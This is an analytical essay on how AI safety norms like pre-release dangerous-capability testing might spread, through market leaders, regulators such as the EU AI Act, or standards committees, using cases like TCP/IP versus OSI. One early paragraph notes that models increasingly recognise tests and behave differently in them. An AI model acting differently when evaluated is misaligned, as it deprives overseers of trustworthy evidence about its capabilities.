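# Does Market Dominance or Regulatory Reach Decide Which AI Safety Norms Spread Globally?

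## What it means for an AI safety norm to spread

An AI safety norm is a practice meant to reduce harm from artificial intelligence that other people expect developers or users to follow, whether or not a law requires it. One such norm is testing a new model for dangerous abilities before release. The developer tries to find out whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer networks or manipulate people, and uses the results to decide on what terms to release it. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all run these tests. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), all three have warned that, based on their tests, they could not rule out harmful biological, cyber or chemical capabilities in their models.

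There are three competing explanations for why a company in Seoul, São Paulo or Shenzhen that is about to release a model of similar strength would run the tests too. The first is that the largest suppliers set the practice, and everyone else copies them or buys from them. The second is that a regulator with a large market makes testing a condition of sale, and companies find it simpler to test everywhere than to follow different practices in different markets. The third is that experts from many countries agree on a written procedure in a standards committee, and the industry adopts it.

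The norm has several parts, and a company can adopt some without the others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the main ones. Developers use threat modelling, which means working out how a given harm could come about, step by step. They test the model with fixed sets of questions and tasks, and with red-teaming, in which people or automated systems attack it to find weaknesses. They then compare the results with a threshold chosen in advance. If the model could meaningfully help a novice create a chemical or biological weapon, for example, the developer adds security measures, limits on use and real-time monitoring. The results can be hard to interpret, because red-teaming results vary with who does the attacking and with what tools, and models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them than in ordinary use. Two developers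 can both truthfully say that they test their models even if one does far less than the other.

### Four levels of adoption

Whether the norm has reached the company in Seoul depends on what counts as adoption. The weakest form is a mention in a document. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 and the generative AI guide from ASEAN, the regional association of Southeast Asian governments, both set out expectations about managing risk, but neither is a promise by a particular developer.

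A formal commitment goes further, because a named developer publicly promises to do the testing. Developers usually make this promise in a frontier safety framework, a published policy for testing their most capable models for severe risks and deciding what to do about them. Amazon's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), commits the company to "maximal capability evaluations and safeguards evaluations prior to deployment", with a review by senior leaders before launch. The paper found no clear mention of anyone whose role is to challenge those leaders.

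A norm changes practice when a developer runs the tests on the model it is about to release, lets the results affect the release, and would not have done so without the norm. Outsiders can sometimes observe the first two conditions. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. It is much harder to establish whether those companies would have acted the same way without any shared expectation.

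The most demanding level is practice that outsiders have checked. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that published information is not enough for this, because it rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. They want independent auditors to verify developers' claims using non-public material, and they define four assurance levels, ranging from audits that rely heavily on what the company says to audits that could rule out serious deception by the company. They judge that the two highest levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible and that current practice reaches only the lowest. Even the best-checked testing therefore still depends largely on what developers tell auditors.

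### Why documents and pledges overstate spread

Mentions of a safety norm and commitments to it are easy to count, but adding up lists of signatories counts some companies more than once. Sixteen developers from several countries signed safety commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and seventeen Chinese companies made their own pledges that December. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks. By the end of that year, more than two dozen had signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 that providers of general-purpose models can use to show compliance with EU law. Seven of those signatories had also signed the White House's voluntary commitments of 2023 and 2024.

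A company also risks little by signing. The White House commitments carried no penalty for companies that ignored them and no mechanism for monitoring what companies did. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how far companies had kept their promises. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence on each for all 16 signatories, up to the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every case separately and agreed about three quarters of the time, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI at 83 and Apple at 13, whereas a count of signatures would put adoption at 100 percent.

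Companies met some commitments more fully than others. Every company published an account of what its models can do, which also helps to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had red-teamed their models against all the risks that the commitment listed. Fourteen of the 16 companies received full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but many of them made no audio or image models and so had nothing to label. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, while the eight that signed that September averaged about 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, some of the behaviour that appears to result from the pledge predates it.

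These scores can understate what companies do, because a company that tests thoroughly but publishes nothing scores zero. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights (the trained parameters that make up a model), where secrecy can be a sensible precaution. The scores can also overstate practice, because a company earned credit for a constructive step even when it also did things that worked against it. The gap between 100 and 53 is too wide to attribute with any confidence to companies not publishing what they do.

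Governments show a similar pattern. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report written mainly at research institutes in Beijing, assessed the readiness of 24 countries from public information. About two thirds had reasonably stable arrangements for setting and updating standards. Fewer than 40 percent had them for red-teaming and evaluation, and only about a quarter for reporting incidents. A country that can write a testing standard but can't carry out the tests will struggle to tell whether anyone follows it. The sample is small, and the assessment covers states, so it does not directly measure what developers do.

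### Three ways to reach a common practice

The three explanations correspond to a distinction that researchers on technical standards drew before AI safety became a policy subject. *Multi-mode standardisation* (Wiegmann, de Vries and Blind, 2017) reviewed studies of how industries settle on common solutions and sorted them into three modes.

In market-based standard-setting, companies compete by bringing rival solutions to market. Coordination comes late, when the products are already spreading, and others follow because a growing number of users makes one option the safer choice. The contest between VHS and Betamax video cassettes is the classic example. A gatekeeper, a firm that controls access to something others need, can also attach conditions to that access. Wiegmann and colleagues note that firms that design the architecture of software and networks may hold a position similar to a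 government's.

Committee-based standard-setting reverses the order, since companies and other interested parties try to agree on a specification before products reach the market. They negotiate inside a standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which convenes committees to write common specifications. Adoption is voluntary. Firms adopt a standard because a shared specification lowers the cost of dealing with one another, because customers ask for it, or because an open process has given it legitimacy. Adoption is far from automatic, but the review found that researchers often treat a standard's publication as the end of the process. In the terms used above, a published standard that no one has yet applied counts as a mention in a document.

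In government-based standard-setting, a public authority imposes a solution, which it may have written itself or taken from elsewhere. It can step in while a standard is under development or after several are in use. Others adopt the solution because the authority can compel them to.

That last mode is hard to apply internationally, because a government's power to compel generally ends at its border and there is usually no higher authority to settle disputes among countries. A regulator has to shape conduct abroad by other means, which may include companies' own decisions or imitation by other legislatures. These are the two channels of the Brussels Effect, the spread of EU rules beyond the EU without any treaty that requires it. Companies and governments elsewhere can also take a mandate in a large market as a sign that one solution is about to gain many users.

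Many influential standards came from some combination of markets, committees and governments. Markets and committees produced Ethernet, the technology that links computers in an office. Governments and committees produced the standard shipping container and GSM, the mobile telephone standard that began in Europe. All three contributed to the internet protocols and to the plugs that charge electric cars in Europe. The review gathers published cases, mostly from information technology and telecommunications and mostly from Europe and the United States, so it cannot show how common such combinations are. But its cases are enough to cast doubt on starting from the assumption that only one of the three decides which standards spread. A law may give force to a committee's text, and the text may record what the leading firms were already doing. In such cases, it is useful to establish whether the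 government, the committee or the firms moved first, and what each added.

### Why safety norms do not enforce themselves

Most of this research concerns compatibility standards, which are specifications that let products work together. Their strength comes from network effects, meaning that each adopter gains when others adopt the same standard. For example, two makers of charging plugs might each earn 10 if the industry adopts their own design, 6 if it adopts the rival's, and 1 if each keeps its own. They may fight for years over which design to choose. Once the industry settles on one, the standard needs little outside enforcement, because the losing maker would cut its earnings from 6 to 1 by going back to its own plug.

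Testing for dangerous abilities has a different arithmetic. Suppose that testing costs a developer 4, in staff time and delay, and removes an expected harm of 20, of which only 1 would have fallen on the developer. The world gains 16 and the developer loses 3. A rival's decision to test does nothing to turn that loss into a gain. (Both sets of figures are invented for illustration.) In general a developer has a private reason to test only if

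s × H + R + F > C

where H is the expected harm that testing removes, s the share of it that the developer would bear, R the extra revenue from customers who want a tested model, F the expected penalty for not testing, and C the cost. The three explanations differ in the term they rely on. Market pressure works by raising R. A regulator raises F, and in doing so depends on the chance of detection as well as the size of the fine. A committee mainly lowers C, by supplying a procedure that each developer would otherwise have to invent, and it may raise R if buyers come to ask for the standard by name.

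The premise of the standards literature is that all parties would benefit from a common solution and disagree only about which one. But a developer may most prefer that its competitors adopt a costly safety norm while it does not. Wiegmann and colleagues briefly allow for this, writing that government intervention in safety standards may be justified where private actors would otherwise settle on solutions that harm others. However, as Bengio and colleagues point out, AI can cause harm outside the country where its developer works, and the developer's own government then also has less reason to intervene.

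Some safety norms are less extreme. Labels that mark a picture as AI-generated are somewhat like plugs, because they are useful only if other companies' software can read them. The eight White House signatories that made audio or image models averaged 84 percent on labelling, the highest average for any commitment, and six of the eight sat on the steering committee of the coalition that writes the leading technical format. We would expect this if compatibility helps a norm spread, though labelling may also have been cheaper or easier to document.

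### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the main legal attempt to change developers' calculations across borders. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, it sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk. It bans nine practices, such as social scoring. High-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications or scores exams, must meet detailed requirements, while systems of limited or minimal risk face lighter duties or none. Most of the high-risk rules will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028 because EU legislators postponed them in the summer of 2026, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. Duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task, have applied since August 2025. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every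 provider must draw up technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk", must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, and report incidents. The Act's *Article 55* also requires them to evaluate their models and document adversarial testing, so for them a version of the testing norm is already law. The Act's *Article 2* covers providers anywhere in the world if they place a system or model on the EU market, and also covers providers and deployers abroad when people in the EU use their system's output. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand access to general-purpose models for evaluation and fine their providers up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement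 Phase Begins* (2026).

### What each explanation predicts

A developer in Seoul that sells in Europe, uses an American company's tests and cites an ISO standard could fit all three explanations. Three facts help to separate them: when the developer changed its practice, whose procedure its wording follows, and whether it does the same for customers in places where no rule applies. The predictions below concern changes in practice, because any of the three explanations could explain why a developer signed a commitment.

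| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The largest suppliers make their own practice the default (market-based) | Developers elsewhere take up the leaders' tests before any law requires them. Customers or gatekeepers ask for the tests. Adoption grows with the leaders' market share. | The leaders' products sell widely abroad, yet rivals there win customers without testing. The leaders themselves cut back on testing when it costs them sales. |
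| A powerful regulator exports its law (government-based) | Practice changes around legal deadlines and after enforcement. Companies that sell in the regulated market also test models they sell elsewhere, or other countries pass and enforce similar laws. | Companies tested just as much before the law. They test only for the regulated market, or keep products out of it. Other countries copy the text and enforce nothing. |
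| Standards committees settle the matter (committee-based) | Developers in different countries switch to the same written procedure after its publication, including where no law refers to it. | The standard arrives after practice has settled and merely describes it. Developers use it only where a law or a large buyer insists, or claim to follow it without changing their tests. |

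## How a large market makes one supplier's practice the common one

The market-based explanation draws on the economics of network effects. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) describes three ways these effects arise. A telephone is more useful when it reaches more people. A personal computer is more useful when many others own the same kind, because more software becomes available for it. A car is easier to maintain when enough people have bought the model for garages to stock its parts and learn to repair it. In each case, the buyer has to guess how many others will make the same choice.

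### How a market tips

In Katz and Shapiro's model, a buyer will pay up to r + v(y) for a product, where r is what the product is worth to that buyer by itself and v(y) is the extra value of a network of expected size y. Buyers form their expectations, firms then decide how much to sell, and only outcomes in which those expectations come true count as equilibria. The same costs and tastes can produce several equilibria, including some in which many firms share the market and others in which only one firm sells anything. If buyers expect a firm to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and it does dominate as a result.

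Chance can tip a market, just as expectations can. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and no driver cares which side of the road to use. If one side happens to get far enough ahead, the remaining drivers choose it too. His formal version has two groups of buyers who arrive in random order, one leaning towards technology A and the other towards technology B, and each earlier adopter adds to a technology's value. Suppose that each group values its favourite at 6 more than the alternative, and that each earlier adopter adds 0.1. (These figures, like any others in this section not attributed to a source, are invented.) Buyers who lean towards A will choose it until B is more than 60 adopters ahead, after which every buyer chooses B. The same holds in reverse if A gets that far ahead. Until then, the lead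 moves up or down by one with each arrival, like a tally of coin tosses, so the market eventually tips to one technology or the other.

Arthur concluded that even an observer who knows every buyer's tastes and every cost can't predict which technology will win, that the winner need not be the better one, and that a small subsidy may not dislodge it. Farrell and Klemperer, surveying the later literature, add that new firms find it hard to enter a market once it has tipped.

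Arthur's technologies have no owners, whereas real standards are often backed by firms that choose deliberately. Wiegmann and colleagues recount that economists including Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner modelled this situation as a "battle of the sexes", a game in which both players want to make the same choice but each has a different favourite. The charging-plug makers described earlier are in this position. The result can be a war of attrition, in which each side blocks agreement and hopes the other will give in first.

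### How much of the market a safer standard needs

Suppose that two standards compete, A is the safer one, and a share x of the market uses it. Each adopter of A receives

a + bx

and each adopter of B receives

a' + b(1 − x)

where a and a' are what the standards are worth without any other users, and b is the strength of the network effect. A is the better choice for the next adopter when

x > 1/2 + (a' − a)/(2b)

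If the two standards are equally good in themselves, the one with more than half the market wins. If the safer standard costs each adopter 4 more, then a' − a is 4 (the table sets a at 6 and a' at 10), and the market share the safer standard must exceed to win depends on b. With b at 10, that threshold is 1/2 + 4/20, or 70 percent. With b at 2, it is 1/2 + 4/4, or 150 percent, so the safer standard cannot win at any market share.

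| Share using safer standard A | Strong network effect (b = 10): A pays / B pays | Weak network effect (b = 2): A pays / B pays |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11 / 15 | 7 / 11 |
| 70% | 13 / 13 | 7.4 / 10.6 |
| 90% | 15 / 11 | 7.8 / 10.2 |
| 100% | 16 / 10 | 8 / 10 |

In the bottom row, everyone already uses the safer standard. Leaving it would lower an adopter's payoff from 16 to 10 if the network effect is strong, but would raise it from 8 to 10 if the effect is weak, and others would soon leave too. The safer standard can hold the market only if b is greater than a' − a, so the benefit of doing what everyone else does must exceed the value an adopter gives up for safety.

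When b is 10, a supplier with 75 percent of users can make the safer version its only version, and the rest of the market has a reason to follow. A supplier with only 60 percent will start to lose users if it does the same. So if network effects are spreading a norm, adoption should jump once the leader's share passes some threshold, rather than rise in step with that share.

In the model, how long a sponsor must keep paying also depends on b. When b is 10, the payment that would persuade the next adopter to choose A is 14 − 20x. It falls from 14 as others join and reaches zero at 70 percent, after which the sponsor can stop paying. When b is 2, the payment is 6 − 4x, which is still 2 when the whole market has joined. A government or a rich company could therefore set off the spread of A with a temporary programme when b is 10, but would have to keep paying indefinitely when b is 2.

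If b is zero, the safer practice costs the developer 4 more at every market share. Labels on AI-generated images come closer to the first case. Testing a model for dangerous abilities looks much more like the second, although results are easier to compare when everyone runs the same tests.

A practice with no network effect of its own can still spread as part of a product that has one. Suppose a supplier builds a filter against dangerous requests into an AI system that people choose because everyone else's software works with it. Users then get the filter whether or not they care about it. This works only as long as rivals cannot join the same network. If a rival's system works with all the same software, both products offer the same network benefit, and the cheaper one without the filter wins regardless of market share.

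Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility even where it would benefit society as a whole, while small firms tend to favour it, sometimes even where it would harm society overall. Economists usually regard the leader's reluctance as a problem, but in this case it would protect the safety practice. The leader cannot always prevent compatibility, however. In *Four Paths to Compatibility*, Farrell and Simcoe (2011) list four ways to reach it, which are following a leader, uncoordinated adoption, negotiation in a standards body, and the use of converters or several systems at once. A converter would let users reach the leader's network without going through its filter.

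### The dispute over lock-in

If chance can decide which standard wins, industries may get stuck with bad ones. The QWERTY keyboard is the most famous supposed example. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that typists were trapped with an inferior layout because few people trained on the rival Dvorak design and few machines offered it.

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, replied that economists were treating three different claims as one. The first is that early choices have lasting effects, which is true of any economy with durable machines and may do no harm. The second is that people sometimes regret choices they made without information that nobody had at the time. The third, which would be a problem for defenders of markets, is that people end up with a worse standard even though they knew of a better one and had a feasible way to get it.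 Liebowitz and Margolis think this seldom happens.

Liebowitz and Margolis make their case with a numerical example of Arthur's. The first adopter gets a payoff of 10 from technology A and 4 from technology B, but B improves faster as people adopt it. If all adopters share in the eventual benefits, B is better for everyone once there are more than 30 of them. Arthur's adopters nevertheless choose A one after another. Liebowitz and Margolis consider what the adopters might know. If they all know the payoffs and expect a large market, they can choose B from the start. If nobody knows the payoffs, the mistake was unavoidable. If only a few people know, one of them could acquire B, pay the early adopters to use it and recover the money from later ones. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that with 100 eventual adopters, and benefits that depend on how many came before, an owner of B could profitably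 spend up to 2,090 on these payments, compared with 1,450 for an owner of A.

The history of home video shows that an early lead does not always decide which standard becomes common. Sony began selling its Betamax recorder in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. The rival VHS format used a larger cassette, which allowed longer recordings at the same picture quality. When the American company RCA began selling a four-hour VHS machine for $1,000 in the summer of 1977, Betamax's backers cut their price to $996. VHS was still outselling Betamax in the United States within months, because buyers' wish to record whole films and football games outweighed Sony's head start.

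The argument about expectations is less convincing, because expectations can sustain either outcome. Everyone can choose B if they all expect it to win, but if everyone expects A to win, nobody gains by choosing B alone. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) found that rational expectations about what later adopters will do can make lock-in worse.

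David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, argued that sceptics of inferior lock-in assume what they need to prove. They infer that a standard must be nearly the best available because someone would otherwise have profited by replacing it, but in his view this presumes that markets correct the failure in dispute. He also asked why only those who suspect a failure should bear the burden of proof, when the sceptics had not calculated how far actual outcomes were from the best possible ones. That complaint is fair, but it doesn't establish how often bad lock-in occurs. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) maintain that claims of inferior lock-in lack empirical support in private markets, but concede that less is known about other settings. AI safety norms belong partly to those other settings because regulators and standards committees help write them.

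Both sides mainly ask whether a market finds the standard that is best for its users. A safety norm raises a different problem because much of its benefit goes to people who are neither buyers nor sellers. In the example with b at 10, each adopter receives 16 if everyone uses the safer standard and 20 if everyone uses the cheaper one. An owner of the cheaper standard could therefore outbid an owner of the safer one by as much as 4 per adopter, so the mechanism that Liebowitz and Margolis rely on to rescue good standards would work against the safer one. If the safer standard would have spared outsiders a harm of 9 per adopter, the world is worse off by 5 per adopter when the cheaper one wins.

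### Gatekeepers

A firm does not need a network effect in the safety practice itself if it controls something that others want. Suppose that access to a gatekeeper's customers is worth v to a developer, and that the gatekeeper grants it only to developers who follow a practice that costs c. The developer will follow the practice if

v > c

Browser makers hold this kind of position over websites, and a cloud company could in principle refuse to host AI models that their developers had not tested. In the previous section's inequality, such a refusal would raise R, the revenue that depends on having tested.

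In this condition, v is how much more access is worth to the developer than its next-best option. If one store's customers are worth 30 to a developer and no other store exists, v is 30, and the developer will accept a practice that costs 4. If a second store offers customers worth 27 and doesn't require the practice, v falls to 3, which is less than the practice costs, and the developer leaves. A very large firm with one permissive competitor may therefore have less power to impose a practice than a smaller firm with none.

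The gatekeeper also has to want the practice enough to lose some business over it. Suppose 100 developers use its store, each one who adopts the practice is worth an extra 2 to the gatekeeper in avoided scandals, and each one who leaves costs it 10 in fees. If 10 leave and the other 90 comply, the gatekeeper gains 180 and loses 100. If 20 leave, it gains 160 and loses 200, so a gatekeeper that cares only about profit will drop the requirement. Market size spreads a safety norm by this route only when the dominant firm wants the norm and can exclude developers who refuse it.

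Exclusion in turn depends on finding out who has refused. A developer can promise to run the tests and then skip them. If the gatekeeper catches a fraction p of those who do, cheating saves c and puts p × v at risk, so the practice changes only when

p × v > c

With v at 30 and c at 4, the gatekeeper must catch more than about 13 percent of cheats to give developers a purely financial reason to test. If it catches 10 percent, every developer has a reason to sign but no purely financial reason to test. In this way, a norm can be formally adopted by every developer without changing what they do.

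A developer may accept the terms without benefiting from them. Gruber makes this argument about states in *Ruling the World*, using European monetary union and the North American Free Trade Agreement as examples. He argues that some members of a voluntary arrangement may be worse off than they were before it existed. They stay because the members who benefit have "go-it-alone power", meaning that many of them would continue to gain even if the losers left. A small AI company could be in the same position. It might earn 10 before the leading firms agree on a testing requirement, 6 if it then joins them, and 3 if it stays out and loses access to their customers. It will join and be 4 worse off than before. That may be good for public safety, but the company will have an incentive to do as little testing as it can get away with.

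### When power picks the standard

Gruber's argument resembles one the political scientist Stephen Krasner made in 1991, in "Global Communications and National Power: Life on the Pareto Frontier". The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes from which no party can gain unless another loses. Many scholars of international cooperation had focused on how governments reach the frontier, for instance by sharing information and building institutions that make promises credible. Krasner thought that the main disputes in global communications were over which point on the frontier to choose, and that the relative power of states decided them.

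The two plug makers from the previous section illustrate his point. Better information would help them see that they should agree on one design, but it would not settle whose design to use. The maker that is better able to wait is likely to have its design adopted.

Krasner found that outcomes in communications varied with states' interests and power. States created international rules for sharing radio frequencies and for telecommunications, which no state could settle alone, and those rules changed as national power shifted. States created no regime (a shared set of principles, rules and procedures) for radio broadcasting across borders or for observing other countries from space, where power was lopsided and states disagreed about basic principles. A country with a strong transmitter, for example, can reach its neighbour's listeners without the neighbour's agreement.

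Krasner's account fits AI norms that resemble compatibility standards. If all the major companies want image labels that every program can read, but each prefers its own format, we should expect the strongest company or government to have the most say. Mobile telephone standards such as GSM offer a test of the same idea. Costly testing fits less easily, since each party may prefer to leave it to the others. Keohane (2010) points out in *Stephen Krasner* that Krasner himself accepted that his argument was logically consistent with the analysis of such failures of cooperation, and the disagreement was about emphasis.

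Fearon (1998) argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that governments face both kinds of problem when they try to cooperate on almost any issue. They must first bargain over which agreement to adopt, then stop one another from breaking it. He allowed that a few agreements, such as air traffic control guidelines, may largely enforce themselves, but in most cases the parties have reasons to break part of the deal.

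Suppose that when either of two countries tests its AI models, it spares both countries a harm of 3. They can choose between two testing procedures. The first costs country X 3.5 and country Y 4.5, and the second reverses those costs. If both countries follow the first procedure, X gains 2.5 and Y gains 1.5, and under the second those gains are reversed. Each country prefers either procedure to having none, so power may well decide which one they adopt. But settling that choice doesn't remove the temptation to stop testing afterwards, because a country that stops while the other continues gets 3 at no cost, which is more than it gains when both test.

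The expectation of dealing with each other again may remove the incentive to stop testing. Suppose that if one country stops, the other stops in the next round and never resumes. Y, which has the worse terms, then chooses between 3 now and 1.5 in every round, and it keeps testing if it values each round at least half as much as the one before. This is the usual reason for thinking that long relationships help cooperation. Fearon adds that they also make the bargaining harder. If Y values each round at 90 percent of the one before, accepting 1.5 immediately is worth 15 in total, while holding out for 2.5 is worth 25 less whatever Y loses by waiting. Y would gain by holding out even if it had to wait four rounds. At 50 percent, it would lose by waiting even one round. Governments that expect a testing rule to last for decades may therefore argue over it for years, and the models go untested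 in the meantime.

Krasner's cases without a regime may be a closer guide than the telecommunications agreements to safety norms that the leading country doesn't want. A country whose companies lead in AI, and which doesn't want to slow them down, is in much the same position as the country with the strong transmitter. It can carry on without an agreement, and weaker countries that want its companies to test more have little to offer in exchange. If the leading country does want the norm, it can impose it on others as a gatekeeper would, for instance by attaching conditions to the AI systems it exports. It must then keep checking that they comply for as long as compliance leaves them worse off.

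## Internet standards and security practices

Computers on different networks can exchange data only if they follow the same protocols, the rules for addressing, splitting and delivering messages. In the 1980s, two families of protocols competed to become the shared standard. TCP/IP, which the internet still uses, grew out of research funded by the US Defense Department. Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) came from committees of the International Organization for Standardization and had the support of governments in Europe, North America and Asia. The network effect was extremely strong, since a protocol becomes more useful as more networks adopt it, and TCP/IP prevailed over OSI, the official standard.

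### How TCP/IP beat OSI

In 1975, the American engineer Vint Cerf and colleagues from several countries submitted a protocol to the CCITT, the international body for telephone standards. According to IEEE Spectrum's *OSI*, the telecom engineers who dominated that body rejected it as too risky and untested. Cerf then joined ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, where he and Robert Kahn developed TCP/IP with a small community of contractors.

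The OSI project began in 1977, on a proposal from the British computer industry. Its supporters wanted computers from different makers to work together, which would weaken the hold of IBM and the telephone monopolies. But the rules let any interested party take part, including those same companies. The committee published its general model in 1984, and the detailed standards followed slowly. Computer engineers and telephone engineers disagreed about how data should travel, so they wrote both methods into the standard. The committees approved five different solutions for one layer of the system, according to Maathuis and Smit in *The Battle Between Standards*. They also quote a trade journalist's 1987 estimate that fully testing a single protocol in that layer would take 100 million test scenarios.

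TCP/IP was less complete, but it worked. ARPA paid researchers to build it into popular operating systems, including the version of Unix that many universities used. On 1 January 1983, the agency stopped supporting the older protocol on its own network, the ARPANET, so contractors had to switch to stay connected. The TCP/IP specifications were free, while ISO sold paper copies of its standards. In 1992, the internet engineer David Clark described his community's method as "rough consensus and running code". According to *'Rough consensus and running code' and the Internet-OSI standards war*, the phrase captured the community's political values as well as its technical ones.

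For most of this period, official policy favored OSI over the internet protocols. The Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015) reports that almost every government outside the United States opposed the internet protocols as a non-standard American technology. The US government, their main sponsor, also backed OSI. In 1988, the Commerce Department told federal agencies to buy OSI products from August 1990.

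This mandate was weaker than it looked. *Explaining the Role of GOSIP* (Cerf and Mills, 1990) described its terms just before it took effect. Agencies could buy other protocols alongside OSI and keep their existing equipment. Agency heads could waive the rule, and NIST, the standards agency that issued it, was not responsible for enforcing it. Agencies could therefore expect almost no penalty for ignoring the mandate, and those that needed a network right away had good reason to buy what already worked. NIST removed the requirement in May 1995 (*Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2*, 1995).

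The National Science Foundation (NSF), a different American agency, attached a condition to its funding that did change practice. Maathuis and Smit report that in 1985 the NSF required any university that took its money for an internet connection to use TCP/IP. It then spent $57.9 million over seven and a half years on NSFNET, the national network that joined the regional and campus ones. *NSFNET*, the project's final report, records 217 connected networks in July 1988 and 50,766 in April 1995. By then 44 percent of them were outside the United States, even though their governments had preferred OSI.

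Users abroad often adopted TCP/IP before their governments did. According to a 1989 trade magazine quoted by Maathuis and Smit, users had forced the Dutch research network to allow TCP/IP, and enthusiasts were quietly breaking the OSI-only rules of its British counterpart. On multinational companies' networks, OSI products carried 2 percent of traffic in 1989 and an estimated 4 percent in 1991, compared with 15 and 18 percent for TCP/IP. Most company traffic still used neither, so the market had not yet settled on either standard. European governments dropped their OSI-only policies in 1994.

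### Whether the market decided

TCP/IP had a head start, so its victory could be a case of lock-in. Chiappa (2013), who lived through the events, called its lead in users "really a Big Deal" in *OSI*, a reply to the IEEE Spectrum history. Maathuis and Smit, however, conclude that nobody got stuck with a standard they knew to be worse. They read what experts had written while buyers were still choosing, and found that most of the technical and economic judgements favoured TCP/IP. Network effects may still have contributed to its victory, but if so they favoured the better standard.

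Private firms also played a large part in the result. *The Business of Internetworking* (2022) argues that histories of the internet overlook companies such as 3Com and Cisco, which sold networking equipment to large organisations with fast-growing demand. But these companies started with an existing base of users, because TCP/IP already ran on most American campus networks by 1986, after years of public spending and two funding conditions. According to a summary of the historian Andrew Russell's argument, quoted in Crocker's *A revolution in Internet point-of-view* (2026), the OSI process was in an important sense more open than the internet's, because the internet's designers had to satisfy only one customer, the Defense Department.

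"Hybrid" is therefore the better description, and Wiegmann and colleagues also classify the internet protocols this way. The US government did much to spread TCP/IP as a funder and as the owner of a network that people wanted to join, but its rules for federal purchasing favored rival protocols that lost. This difference matters for AI because governments also buy, fund and regulate it, and these activities may not all promote the same norms.

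### New IP

In September 2019, Huawei, the carriers China Mobile and China Unicom, and China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology asked the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that had included the CCITT, to start work on a new set of network protocols called New IP. They argued that TCP/IP could not guarantee the delivery times that remote surgery, factory control and holographic calls would need, and that it coped poorly with the many kinds of network being built. Their design included addresses of varying length and more control over how the network treated each packet of data.

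The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open body of engineers that maintains TCP/IP, replied in 2020 that it saw no evidence that the existing protocols could not evolve to meet these needs. It warned that a second design would duplicate its work and make networks less able to connect. RIPE NCC, which allocates internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East, also objected, as did American and European governments. Many critics also feared that the design would make it easier for a state to watch its citizens or cut them off. Huawei maintained that the proposal was purely technical. The ITU did not adopt the programme, though supporters later revived parts of it under other names.

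Approval would not have been enough to get New IP widely adopted. The internet's own engineers have found it hard to replace one part of TCP/IP. They defined IPv6, a new version of IP with far more addresses, in 1996, and IEEE Spectrum reports that it carried about 1 percent of internet traffic in 2013, even though they faced no rival committee and the old addresses were running out. New IP would have had to replace the same installed equipment, with most of its owners opposed. A government that controls a large home market could still require such a protocol there, which is one reason the objectors took the proposal seriously.

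### Certificate Transparency

TCP/IP won on price, availability and working products, and buyers accepted its weak security. Maathuis and Smit quote a 1994 report by a US government panel that found the internet's routing and its system of names "largely unprotected". Engineers have been trying to add the missing protection ever since. Their efforts are a closer match for AI safety norms than the contest over protocols, because the organisation that pays for a protection often gets little of the benefit.

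One of those protections concerns website certificates. A certificate is a file that a browser uses to check that it has reached the real site. Companies called certificate authorities issue certificates after checking that the applicant controls the site's name. Browsers trust many such authorities, and in general any of them can issue a certificate for any site, so one careless authority puts everyone at risk. In 2011, intruders broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and created false certificates for Google's sites, which someone then used to spy on people in Iran.

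Certificate Transparency makes false certificates easier to find, though it does not stop certificate authorities from issuing them by mistake. Before issuing a certificate, an authority sends the details to several public logs. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which commits the log's operator to publishing the entry within a set period. The authority attaches the timestamps to the certificate, and browsers check for them when someone visits the site. Anyone can search the logs, so a bank that finds a certificate it never requested can have it revoked, and browser makers can ask the authority how it happened. The logs are append-only, and their cryptographic structure exposes any attempt to remove or change an entry.

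Google engineers devised Certificate Transparency, and the IETF published a specification in 2013, but this was not enough to make it common practice. The SSL Store's *Chrome Delays Certificate Transparency Requirement to 2018* (2017) noted that logging was still optional for most certificate authorities, so the logs could not show all the certificates in use. An authority that logged everything would have done the work and exposed its own errors, while much of the benefit went to other companies' customers.

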